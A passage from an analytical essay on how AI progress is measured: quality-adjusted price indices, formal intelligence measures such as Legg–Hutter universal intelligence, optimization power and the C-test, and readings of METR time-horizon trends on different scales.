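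Zhu then removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into models' training data and fitted the scale again. The ranking of models hardly changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.998), but the distances between models did. When Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the yearly fall in price shrank from 59 to 32 percent. Under the study's main method, which allows for error in the estimates, it shrank from 40 to 29 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Uncertainty about the distances on a capability scale can thus make a quality-adjusted price index uncertain too, even though the index is measured in dollars.

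### Tokens and tasks

An analyst can avoid the problem of intervals by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, because relabelling the levels does not change that cost. Epoch AI did this and found that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across benchmarks and performance levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

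However, a token is a unit of text, and models differ in how many they need for the same work. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do equally well. The total cost fell to about a third, although each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. Conversely, a model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task if it uses many more of them.

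Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute the gap between their estimates and Epoch AI's partly to the extra tokens that reasoning models use, but their study also covers a later period and more models.

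A 2026 Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman also includes the number of tokens in its measure of cost. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the report tracks the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Zhu's attempt to measure the price per completed task was less successful. One version of the index rises by 36 percent a year, another by 120 percent, and a third falls by 38 percent. The versions cover different periods, and all three are compatible with no change. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The data include just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

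| Source | What buyers pay for | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from a model at a fixed level | 9- to 900-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark task at a fixed score | 13-fold fall |
| Zhu | A token, adjusted for capability | 40% fall |
| Zhu | A completed task, adjusted for capability | Between a 38% fall and a 120% rise |
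| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run on a frontier model | 3- to 18-fold rise |

The last row describes the newest models, which are larger and reason at greater length. Buyers can get last year's performance for much less, but they pay more for this year's best. Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore comes from developers and users being willing to spend more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, improved only about half as fast (measured in log-odds). Spending made much less difference to progress in mathematics and software engineering.

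"The price of intelligence" does not fall at a single rate, even at a fixed level. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall by 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches a level and by 32 percent a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. If sustained for a year, these rates would cut costs about 75-fold and 5-fold. Averaging over all levels requires weights, as averaging haircuts and translation did.

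Prices also include profits. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first developer to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price reflects competition rather than better technology. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

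All the figures for a fixed level of performance measure access to abilities that AI systems already have. If the price of answering a science question correctly falls 13-fold, a buyer can get 13 times as many answers of the same quality for the same money. This may transform a business, but it does not show that any AI system can answer a harder question.

### Earnings and ability

One could instead measure the best systems by what they earn. But even if people pay more for better work, a system that earns ten times as much isn't necessarily ten times as capable. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). A simplified version of his model has only two musicians.

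Suppose a concert of quality q gives each listener enjoyment worth 10q dollars, but attending takes an evening the listener values at $80. A musician of quality 10 can charge $20, because 100 − 80 = 20, and one of quality 11 can charge $30. Each musician can attract a larger audience, but each additional listener costs a cent more to reach than the previous one. Both therefore expand their audiences until reaching one more listener costs as much as a ticket.

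| | Quality 10 | Quality 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket price | $20 | $30 |
| Audience | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Earnings after costs | $20,000 | $45,000 |

Suppose one musician is 10 percent better than another but earns 125 percent more. Listeners will pay extra for the better musician because making up for a weaker performance by attending more concerts would take more evenings, and a musician can play to 3,000 people with the same effort as to 2,000. Similarly, a company that must check every answer by hand may pay much more for a slightly more reliable AI model, and the developer can run as many copies of that model as its computers allow.

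The figure of 10 percent depends on a scale, since the example measures quality by the dollar value of a listener's enjoyment. A critic who rated concerts differently might think the better musician far more than 10 percent better. But however talent is measured, if broadcasting halves the cost of reaching listeners in Rosen's model, both musicians double their audiences and earnings without playing any better.

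A large gain in ability can also bring in very little money. The best chess programs improved their odds of winning about 72,000-fold between 1984 and 2020, yet Stockfish, one of the best, is free to download and has no sales revenue. Most players would also lose to much weaker programs, so they have little reason to pay for a better one.

AI companies' revenue is growing very quickly, but revenue alone doesn't show how much of the growth came from better models and how much from more customers, heavier use or changes in price. Sherwood News reported, citing OpenAI's finance chief, that the company's annualized revenue more than tripled, from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI did improve its models, but it could have achieved the same growth without doing so by attracting twice as many customers who each bought two thirds more at the same prices.

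### Output as an effect of intelligence

The measured effect of AI also depends on which stage of production economists measure. Suppose a software company uses AI to write three times as much code but releases only a third more programs. An economist could report a threefold increase in output by counting lines of code, or an increase of only a third by counting releases.

Releases might lag behind because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product, or because much of the extra code is not worth releasing. If reviewing is the obstacle, the company could release far more software by hiring reviewers, without changing its AI. A modest improvement in an AI system's ability to review code could have the same effect, and releases might then increase much faster than the system's abilities.

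The output of the whole economy can change independently of machine intelligence. If developers stopped improving their models today and businesses spent the next ten years learning to use them, output could grow for all ten years, and even accelerate, while the models stayed the same. If a developer instead built a much more intelligent system and kept it switched off, the system would not raise output. Economic output therefore defines a growth rate for the effects of intelligence, given a choice of prices and a way of adjusting for quality, but not for intelligence itself.

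People often need to know about AI's economic effects. A government preparing for unemployment can learn more from wages and hiring than from a capability index, and some forecasters define an AI takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. But a forecaster who uses output to test the singularity hypothesis also has to show that machines' growing ability to improve themselves caused output to accelerate, because cheaper chips, more users or better-organised businesses could produce the same acceleration.

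## Universal intelligence, optimization power and difficulty in bits

Prices depend on buyers, IQ norms on other test-takers, chess ratings on opponents, and task lengths on the professionals whose attempts are timed. Some theorists of computation have tried to define a scale on which a machine's score doesn't depend on any other person or machine.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a verbal definition on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that answers each of the agent's actions with an observation and a numerical reward. They consider every environment that a computer program can describe, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1, and define universal intelligence as

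Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all the environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

The weights must be unequal, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. For example, if an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a polynomial they give fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance but rejects this use of Occam's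 razor.

A toy version with three environments shows how the formula works. One environment rewards the agent for always pressing left, another for alternating between left and right, and the third for winning at chess. We can compare two agents, a learner that picks up simple patterns but can't play chess, and a chess machine that can do almost nothing else.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess machine's reward |
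|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.325 | 0.038 |

The learner scores more than eight times as high as the chess machine, and perfect chess adds less than 0.001 to the chess machine's total. Legg and Hutter likewise consider Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, too narrow to have much general intelligence.

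Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition of universal intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The environments also don't change until the agent acts, so a machine that gives the same answers a thousand times faster gets the same score. Much of the growth in effective compute would therefore not count as growth in universal intelligence.

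Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

### An upper limit on intelligence

Universal intelligence has a maximum, so intelligence can't grow exponentially forever on this scale. The highest score, which is below 1, belongs to AIXI, a hypothetical agent that weights every possible environment by its complexity and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. If a machine started at 0.1 and its score doubled every year, it would have to reach 1.6 after four years, which is impossible.

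In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether an upper limit on intelligence rules out an intelligence explosion. He imagines a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1 and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. The best program's intelligence rises steadily to 1 and stops. But if each level I is relabeled as 1/(1 − I), the intelligence of the same programs goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

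Hutter finds the original labels more plausible. A program at t + 0.001 seems to him only slightly more intelligent than one at t, and a perfect program 1,000 times as intelligent as one at 0.001, not infinitely more. This assumes that equal steps in the score are equal steps in intelligence. If the score is the share of available reward that a program collects, a program at 0.999 misses half as much reward as one at 0.998, and someone who cares about errors could call that a large improvement. Hutter allows that a tiny lead could decide which agents survive, as split seconds decide races. He also thinks people are probably far below the maximum but can't rule out that they are close to it.

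The bottom of the scale is also a problem. Some environments give full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that tries to fail scores above zero, and one that acts at random scores higher still. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call it natural to choose the weights so that the random agent scores exactly ½. But then no agent could be even twice as intelligent as the random one, and the "orders of magnitude" in the singularity hypothesis would be impossible by definition.

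### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. A classic theorem shows that changing the machine changes the complexity of everything by at most a constant number of bits, because any such machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program.

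In the formula for universal intelligence, however, the complexities are exponents. Suppose a second reference machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits to describe and pressing left takes 10. No program length changes by more than 8 bits, but the weights of chess and pressing left each change by a factor of 256. The learner now scores 0.101 and the chess machine 0.263, which reverses their ranking.

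Growth rates also depend on the reference machine. Suppose an earlier version of the learner earned 0.4 instead of 0.8 for alternating and was otherwise the same. The upgrade raises the learner's score by 18 percent on the first reference machine and by 98 percent on the second.

Leike and Hutter prove that the general case is as bad as the toy one. For any computable strategy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. On some machines, AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. One of their constructions gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. The construction divides the weight of every other environment by 1,000, which is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to the length of its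 program.

AIXI also needs a reference machine to form its expectations, and a bad one can cripple it. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed strategy but never gives reward again once the agent deviates. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that it is in this environment, it never deviates, so it never learns that deviating would have been harmless. In a task of predicting binary digits, it might copy a strategy that gets one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding a good method of exploration can alleviate such failures, but this does not settle which reference machine an examiner should use for the scores.

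One can reply that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, and suggested allowing only very simple ones. They expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents that cope with a wide range of environments. Their expectation is plausible for how agents rank, but less reassuring for growth rates, which depend on how much intelligence increases.

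The reply also needs a way to identify the natural machines. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one. He supposed that universal machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looked for the long-run share of time spent on each machine, but no stable set of shares exists. One could instead require that a natural machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

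### Optimization power

Yudkowsky has proposed measuring an agent by how unlikely its achievements are. List all the outcomes that could have happened, rank them by how much the agent prefers them, and find the share that is at least as good as the one it achieved. Its *optimization power* is

−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome represents about 20 bits of optimization if only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good, because 1/2^20 is roughly one in a million.

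Suppose a librarian wants ten books in alphabetical order and arranges them perfectly. Ten books have 3,628,800 possible orders, so if we treat all outcomes as equally likely, this is worth 21.8 bits. But if we describe the outcome by how many books are out of place, there are only ten possibilities (0, or 2 through 10), and the same perfect shelf is worth 3.3 bits. A physicist who distinguished every position of every book on the shelf would get another figure. The number of bits depends on how we list the outcomes and what probability we assign to each, and we can't determine these from the librarian's work.

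The worst outcome scores zero bits, so a process with no skill can still score above zero. If the librarian has a strict preference among all 3,628,800 orders, shuffling the books scores about 1.4 bits on average. No arrangement of ten books can score more than 21.8 bits.

Even with an agreed list of outcomes, one has to choose between measuring in bits and measuring in rarity, just as one has to choose between Elo points and odds. If an agent gains ten bits a year, its growth is linear in bits, but the rarity of its achievements grows exponentially, by a factor of about a thousand each year. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) calls such ambiguity a quibble and supposes that intelligence can grow exponentially on some "appropriate and reasonable scale", but both scales look reasonable here.

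One good argument for bits is that they add. If a librarian sorts two separate shelves of ten books, the shares of possible arrangements that are sorted multiply, and the 21.8 bits for each shelf add to 43.6. Bits can therefore be added as lengths can, unlike IQ points. However, sorting a second shelf takes no more intelligence than sorting the first, and a clerk who sorted a hundred shelves would score about 2,180 bits. The total measures how much order the clerk has produced, and one would have to divide it by the time or effort spent to get anything like a measure of ability.

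### Intelligence as a growth rate

In 2011 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a measure based on a guessing game between two programs, a *predictor* and an *evader*. In every round, each chooses 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the digits match; otherwise the evader wins. A predictor *learns* an evader if, after some finite number of rounds, it wins every round from then on.

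Evaders that compute for longer can be harder to predict. Hibbard arranged evaders in levels by how quickly their running time grows as the game gets longer, and defined a predictor's intelligence as the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) revises this measure. The growth rate in the title is that of an evader's running time from round to round, not growth over calendar years.

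They separate the general idea from Hibbard's particular levels. Hibbard took the levels from a standard list of functions whose order is partly arbitrary, so a predictor one level higher might be barely better or vastly better. Any other way of measuring how fast functions grow would yield its own measure of intelligence.

Real numbers are poorly suited to ranking functions by how fast they grow. Suppose we could give every function a real number so that faster-growing functions got larger numbers, with no upper limit. Then for each whole number n we could pick a function fₙ whose number is above n. We could also build a single function g that eventually outgrows all of them, for example by setting g(n) = f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n). The number for g would have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

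The proof covers all functions, including those that can't be the running time of any program. There are only countably many programs, and a countable collection can always be labelled with real numbers that preserve its order. But nothing determines the spacing of these labels, so they would form only an ordinal scale.

Alexander and Hibbard also argue informally that real numbers may not be suitable for measuring intelligence. Each machine in an endless series could be significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another machine could be more intelligent than all of them. If "significantly" means by at least one point, the score of the machine that surpasses the whole series can't be a real number. The argument is valid, but it assumes that a point represents the same difference in intelligence everywhere on the scale.

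As a replacement, they suggest the *ordinal numbers*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and beyond. Despite the name, using these numbers does not by itself make a scale ordinal. In one scheme, the slow-growing hierarchy, ω stands for the function n, ω·2 for 2n, and ω² for n².

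Alexander and Hibbard count it as an advantage that differences between these levels are meaningful. But they also describe a fast-growing hierarchy, on which n + 1 is at level 0, 2n at level 1 and n·2ⁿ at level 2. The step from level 1 to level 2 skips n², n³ and every other fixed power of n, each of which has its own level on the slow-growing hierarchy. The size of a step therefore depends on the hierarchy.

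Ordinary statements about growth also don't carry over to ordinals. Multiplication of ordinals depends on the order of the factors, so ω·2 is larger than ω, but 2·ω equals ω. Doubling the intelligence of a machine at level ω could therefore mean raising it to ω·2 or leaving it at ω. Ordinals have no fractions, so growth of 10 percent a year has no meaning.

Two other number systems, the hyperreal and surreal numbers, include infinite quantities and allow division. Using them here requires a rule for deciding which infinite sets of rounds count as a majority when two running times keep overtaking each other. Mathematicians have proved that suitable rules exist but that nobody can write one down, so ratios of intelligence would exist on such a scale, but no laboratory could report them.

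### Alexander's argument against an explosion

Samuel Alexander had earlier used ordinals to measure what a machine knows. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he imagines an isolated machine that spends forever listing everything it knows to be true. Some programs serve as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints such names forever can stand for ω. The machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all those it knows how to name.

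Alexander then proves that if one such machine, A, knows the code of another, B, and knows that B asserts only truths, then A is more intelligent than B. A can write a program that prints every ordinal name B knows. Because A knows B is truthful, it knows that these are names of ordinals, so its program names an ordinal larger than all of them.

A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and would try to make it truthful. If so, the designer is always more intelligent than the machine it designs, and machines can't produce ever more intelligent successors. Alexander adds that a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. A chain in which every machine knows the code and truthfulness of the next must therefore end, whether or not one accepts his definition of intelligence.

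He does not claim to have ruled out an intelligence explosion. Two machines could each write half of a third and hide their halves from each other, in which case neither would know the whole code and the theorem wouldn't apply. It also doesn't apply to the developers of a neural network, who have a copy of every parameter but no proof that every statement it outputs is true.

The definition also leaves out speed. With unlimited time, a designer can work through by hand anything its design would compute, so the design never ends up knowing more than the designer. But chess programmers routinely lose to programs whose code they know, because they can't do the same computation by hand during a game. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people in intellectual activities with limited time, and Alexander's theorem is compatible with a long series of such machines.

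### Learning efficiency and the C-test

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain level at a game after 10 hours of practice while the other needs 100, the first is ten times as efficient at learning that game. This comparison is sound because hours form a ratio scale. But to get a single number for a system, one has to weigh hours of practice against built-in knowledge and choose which skills to include.

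*Artificiality's First Exam* notes that the designers of the ARC tests don't use Chollet's formalism in practice, but mostly make the puzzles by hand and calibrate their difficulty against human performance. Its author, José Hernández-Orallo, wants to calculate the difficulty of a problem before anyone has solved it. In his C-test, the test-taker sees the beginning of a series and has to continue it. Examiners can start from a rule and generate the series, which is much easier than inferring the rule from the series, so a weak model can set problems that a stronger one fails.

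The measure of difficulty is *Levin complexity*. For a program of ℓ bits that produces the answer in τ steps, it is

Kt = ℓ + log₂ τ

minimised over all programs that give the right answer. The formula comes from a method of blind search that tries all programs, short ones first, and finds this one after at most about 2^ℓ · τ steps. Kt is the logarithm of that number. A 30-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a difficulty of 40 bits, and every further bit doubles the search.

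The 1998 version of the test used a very simple computer as its reference machine. The new version uses a language model, and its programs are prompts in ordinary language. One problem lists Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the prompt that generates it is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The length of a prompt is its total surprise in bits, given the part of the series already shown, and the model's output tokens count as steps. A problem qualifies only if no rival rule of similar complexity predicts a different continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because one simple rule continues it with c and another with d.

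The paper reports results for twelve language models on problems whose difficulty was calculated by a reference model with only 14 billion parameters. The correlation between a problem's difficulty and the models' success on it was −0.79. The models' abilities on the test correlated with the Epoch Capabilities Index at +0.76. The certified problems still extended about 190 bits beyond the reach of the strongest model, listed as GPT5Sol, which is a factor of about 10⁵⁷ in blind search.

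Hernández-Orallo claims that these abilities, which run from zero to infinity in bits, form a ratio scale, and that this makes it possible to quantify the pace of AI progress. The correlations don't test that claim because they are Spearman correlations, which compare only ranks. Squaring every difficulty would leave them unchanged. They are good evidence that calculated difficulty predicts which problems models will fail, but not that the step from 50 to 60 bits equals the step from 100 to 110.

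The claim is based instead on the definition, since bits count the work of a searcher that relies on the reference model's expectations and otherwise tries every possibility. A model that recognises a pattern at once doesn't search in this way. The calculated difficulty is also only an upper limit, because an undiscovered prompt may give a lower figure.

The scale's zero point also depends on the reference model. If that model would continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 with 11 and 13 unprompted, the rule takes zero bits to specify. "The kings and queens of England" is a short prompt that works for a model that has read about them, while a bare computer would need a program containing the whole list. The author regards this as a strength, because it ties the test to human knowledge. But it also makes the scale depend on the people who wrote the reference model's training text, although the scale was supposed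 to need no population.

### What would make a scale absolute

A scale of machine intelligence would be absolute, in the way Thomson's temperature scales were, if it gave the same results on every reasonable reference machine. Nobody has shown that any of these measures meets that condition. Universal intelligence does worst, because a difference of a few bits between reference machines can reverse a ranking. Optimization power replaces the reference machine with a list of outcomes, which is at least as hard to agree on.

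Measures of difficulty in bits are more promising. A problem's Kolmogorov complexity can differ between two reference machines by up to some constant, say 20 bits. Two problems that measure 40 and 60 bits on one machine could therefore measure 60 and 40 on the other. But if they measure 1,000 and 10,000 bits on one machine, the second will be roughly ten times as complex as the first on the other machine too. The choice of machine matters less as the values grow, so only large values should be treated as a ratio scale. Whether the 190 bits in the C-test are enough depends on how much language models differ as reference machines.

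Researchers could check this with Regnault's test, by calculating the difficulty of the same problems with reference models from different developers and comparing the results. If the results agreed, there would be more reason to treat intervals on the C-test as meaningful than intervals on an index that takes them from an assumed curve. The C-test would still measure only the ability to find patterns in series, and forecasters would still have to choose whether to plot bits or the amount of search.

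## Recent AI progress read on several scales

Forecasters who say that AI is speeding up are usually referring to charts of recent models, not to difficulty measured in bits. These charts look different from one another because researchers have plotted the same models on different scales.

The next table covers four well-known models. The capability column gives the index of Ho and colleagues in its original units. Their data end before Claude Opus 4.6. The WinoGrande column gives the score that their fitted curve predicts for each capability on that easy test of common sense, as an example of a benchmark that models have nearly mastered. The time horizons are METR's, rounded, and the last column gives the number of doublings from one minute to each horizon.

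| Model | Released | Capability | Predicted WinoGrande score | Time horizon | Doublings of one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 83% | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 91% | 40 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 93% | 3 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 12 hours | 9.5 |

Dividing each gain by the time between releases gives the speed of progress.

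| Interval | Capability units per year | WinoGrande points per year | Doublings per year | Minutes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 0.39 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 21 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 210 |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | – | – | 4.0 | 1,080 |

All of these figures cover the same three models over the same 29 months. After o1, progress slowed slightly on WinoGrande, where GPT-4 had only 17 points left to gain, but it sped up by 40 percent on the index, by 70 percent when measured in doublings, and tenfold when measured in minutes.

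The growth rate of the horizon rose from about fourfold a year to ninefold and then sixteenfold, which is super-exponential growth.

The newest model with a reported horizon is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its horizon is about one working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew after Opus 4.6 by about 3 doublings a year, slower than in the previous interval, but by about 2,900 minutes a year, almost three times as fast as in that interval. The comparison is rough because the one-week figure is second-hand and comes from a newer set of tasks.

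### The effect of one measurement

The apparent speed-up after GPT-5 depends heavily on the horizon of Opus 4.6, and METR has published more than one version of its horizon estimates. In January 2026, METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. In March it removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves from its fitting program. This made the curves steeper and lowered the horizons of recent models, by up to 20 percent according to METR. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

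Comparing the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 with the January figure for GPT-5 mixes two methods. The next table shows the speed of progress from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 as a multiple of the speed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Figures used | Horizons in minutes | Multiple in doublings | Multiple in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January figures, corrected figure for Opus 4.6 | 3.5, 214, 719 | 1.4 | 12 |
| All before the correction | 3.5, 214, 870 | 1.6 | 15 |
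| Round figures after the correction | 4, 180, 720 | 1.8 | 15 |
| The same, with Opus 4.6 on private tasks only | 4, 180, 431 | 1.1 | 7 |

Using one method throughout makes the speed-up look larger. The 1.8 is sensitive to rounding, and would be 1.5 if GPT-5's horizon were 3.5 hours instead of 3. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public almost removes the speed-up in doublings. The last row assumes that leaving them out would not change the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

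The margin of error is larger than any of these differences. METR's interval for the horizon of Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. Even if the other two horizons were exactly 4 minutes and 3 hours, progress after GPT-5 could have been anywhere from two thirds as fast as before to almost four times as fast.

Growth looks almost constant under a stricter standard of success. METR's 80 percent horizons were 37 seconds for GPT-4, 32 minutes for GPT-5 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, or 2.4 doublings a year before GPT-5 and 2.3 after it. The March correction generally raised 80 percent horizons, but only the Opus 4.6 figure here includes it, so consistent figures would probably show a slight slowdown. Three models are too few to show whether progress sped up in late 2025, even once a scale is chosen.

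### Evidence of a speed-up since 2024

Longer series give firmer evidence. METR calculated how long the best models' time horizon took to double over three periods, using both its original task set and the larger one it adopted in January 2026.

| Models released | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

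METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the first entry for the larger set combines old and new estimates. According to Metavert, the March correction lowered the figure from 131 days to about 129.

Both sets of tasks show faster doubling in recent years, but changing the tasks shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth. On the larger set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, though the models had not changed. The differences in method that METR checked explained only a small part of the shift. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

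The usual comparison of doubling times, 89 days against 196, understates the contrast in one way because the 196-day trend includes the recent fast years. From GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the horizon doubled about every 250 days. But the starting date also makes the recent trend look faster. On the larger set, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and 3.6 in November, so a trend that begins in 2024 starts just after a flat year.

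Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration with a procedure they had first tried on simulated data. They fit two joined straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time, with the date of the bend estimated as part of the fit. They divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it, and counted a ratio above a set threshold as an acceleration. In the simulations they varied the size of the acceleration, the amount of noise and the share of models that sped up. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made the method take about four times as long to detect a change, whereas the size of the acceleration made little difference.

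For real models, the program put the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used. Epoch AI reports that its published index also grew faster after April 2024, by about 90 percent. Ho and colleagues compare their ratio with an earlier finding by Kwa and colleagues that the doubling time of the horizon may have fallen from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75.

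The procedure's false alarm rate averaged 38 percent and ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the record. False alarms may occur partly because the program chooses whichever date gives the best fit, so it can fit a bend to what is only a run of lucky or unlucky results.

The date also doesn't quite fit the usual explanation. Ho and colleagues credit the faster progress mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. An estimate from so few models could easily be off by a few months, so the mismatch doesn't rule the explanation out.

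Even if the bend is real, the two joined lines show progress that sped up once and then held steady. Ho and colleagues' formula converts them into time horizons that grow exponentially both before and after the bend, first by 3.7-fold a year and then by 12.7-fold. The singularity hypothesis requires the speed to keep rising, so a single bend is at most a first step towards confirming it.

### A sigmoid curve through the same horizons

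Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's original horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The fitted curve was steepest at its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. On this reading, the horizon was still rising when they published in February 2026, but its growth rate in minutes per year had already begun to fall.

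METR had rejected a sigmoid curve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no sign of the exponential growth slowing down. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

The two groups disagree partly because they measure errors on different scales. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fit their sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes. A prediction that misses GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes by 20 minutes adds 400 to the total error. A prediction of three minutes for GPT-2, whose real horizon was two seconds, adds only about 9, although it is wrong by a factor of 90. Their curve therefore follows the last few models closely and is little affected by the early ones,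 which have much more influence on METR's line.

An inflection point also depends on the scale. A sigmoid in minutes has one, but its logarithm bends downwards from the start, and another relabelling could move the inflection to almost any date. But if no system ever gets past a certain level, that remains true under any relabelling, so the ceiling is the part of the forecast that new models can test.

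A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's original horizons were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the curve's ceiling should be near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone did not rule out that ceiling. But Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an interval starting at five hours, entirely above the ceiling, and METR later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

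Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They also propose a model in which the horizon is the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from training it to reason. Each ability follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning.

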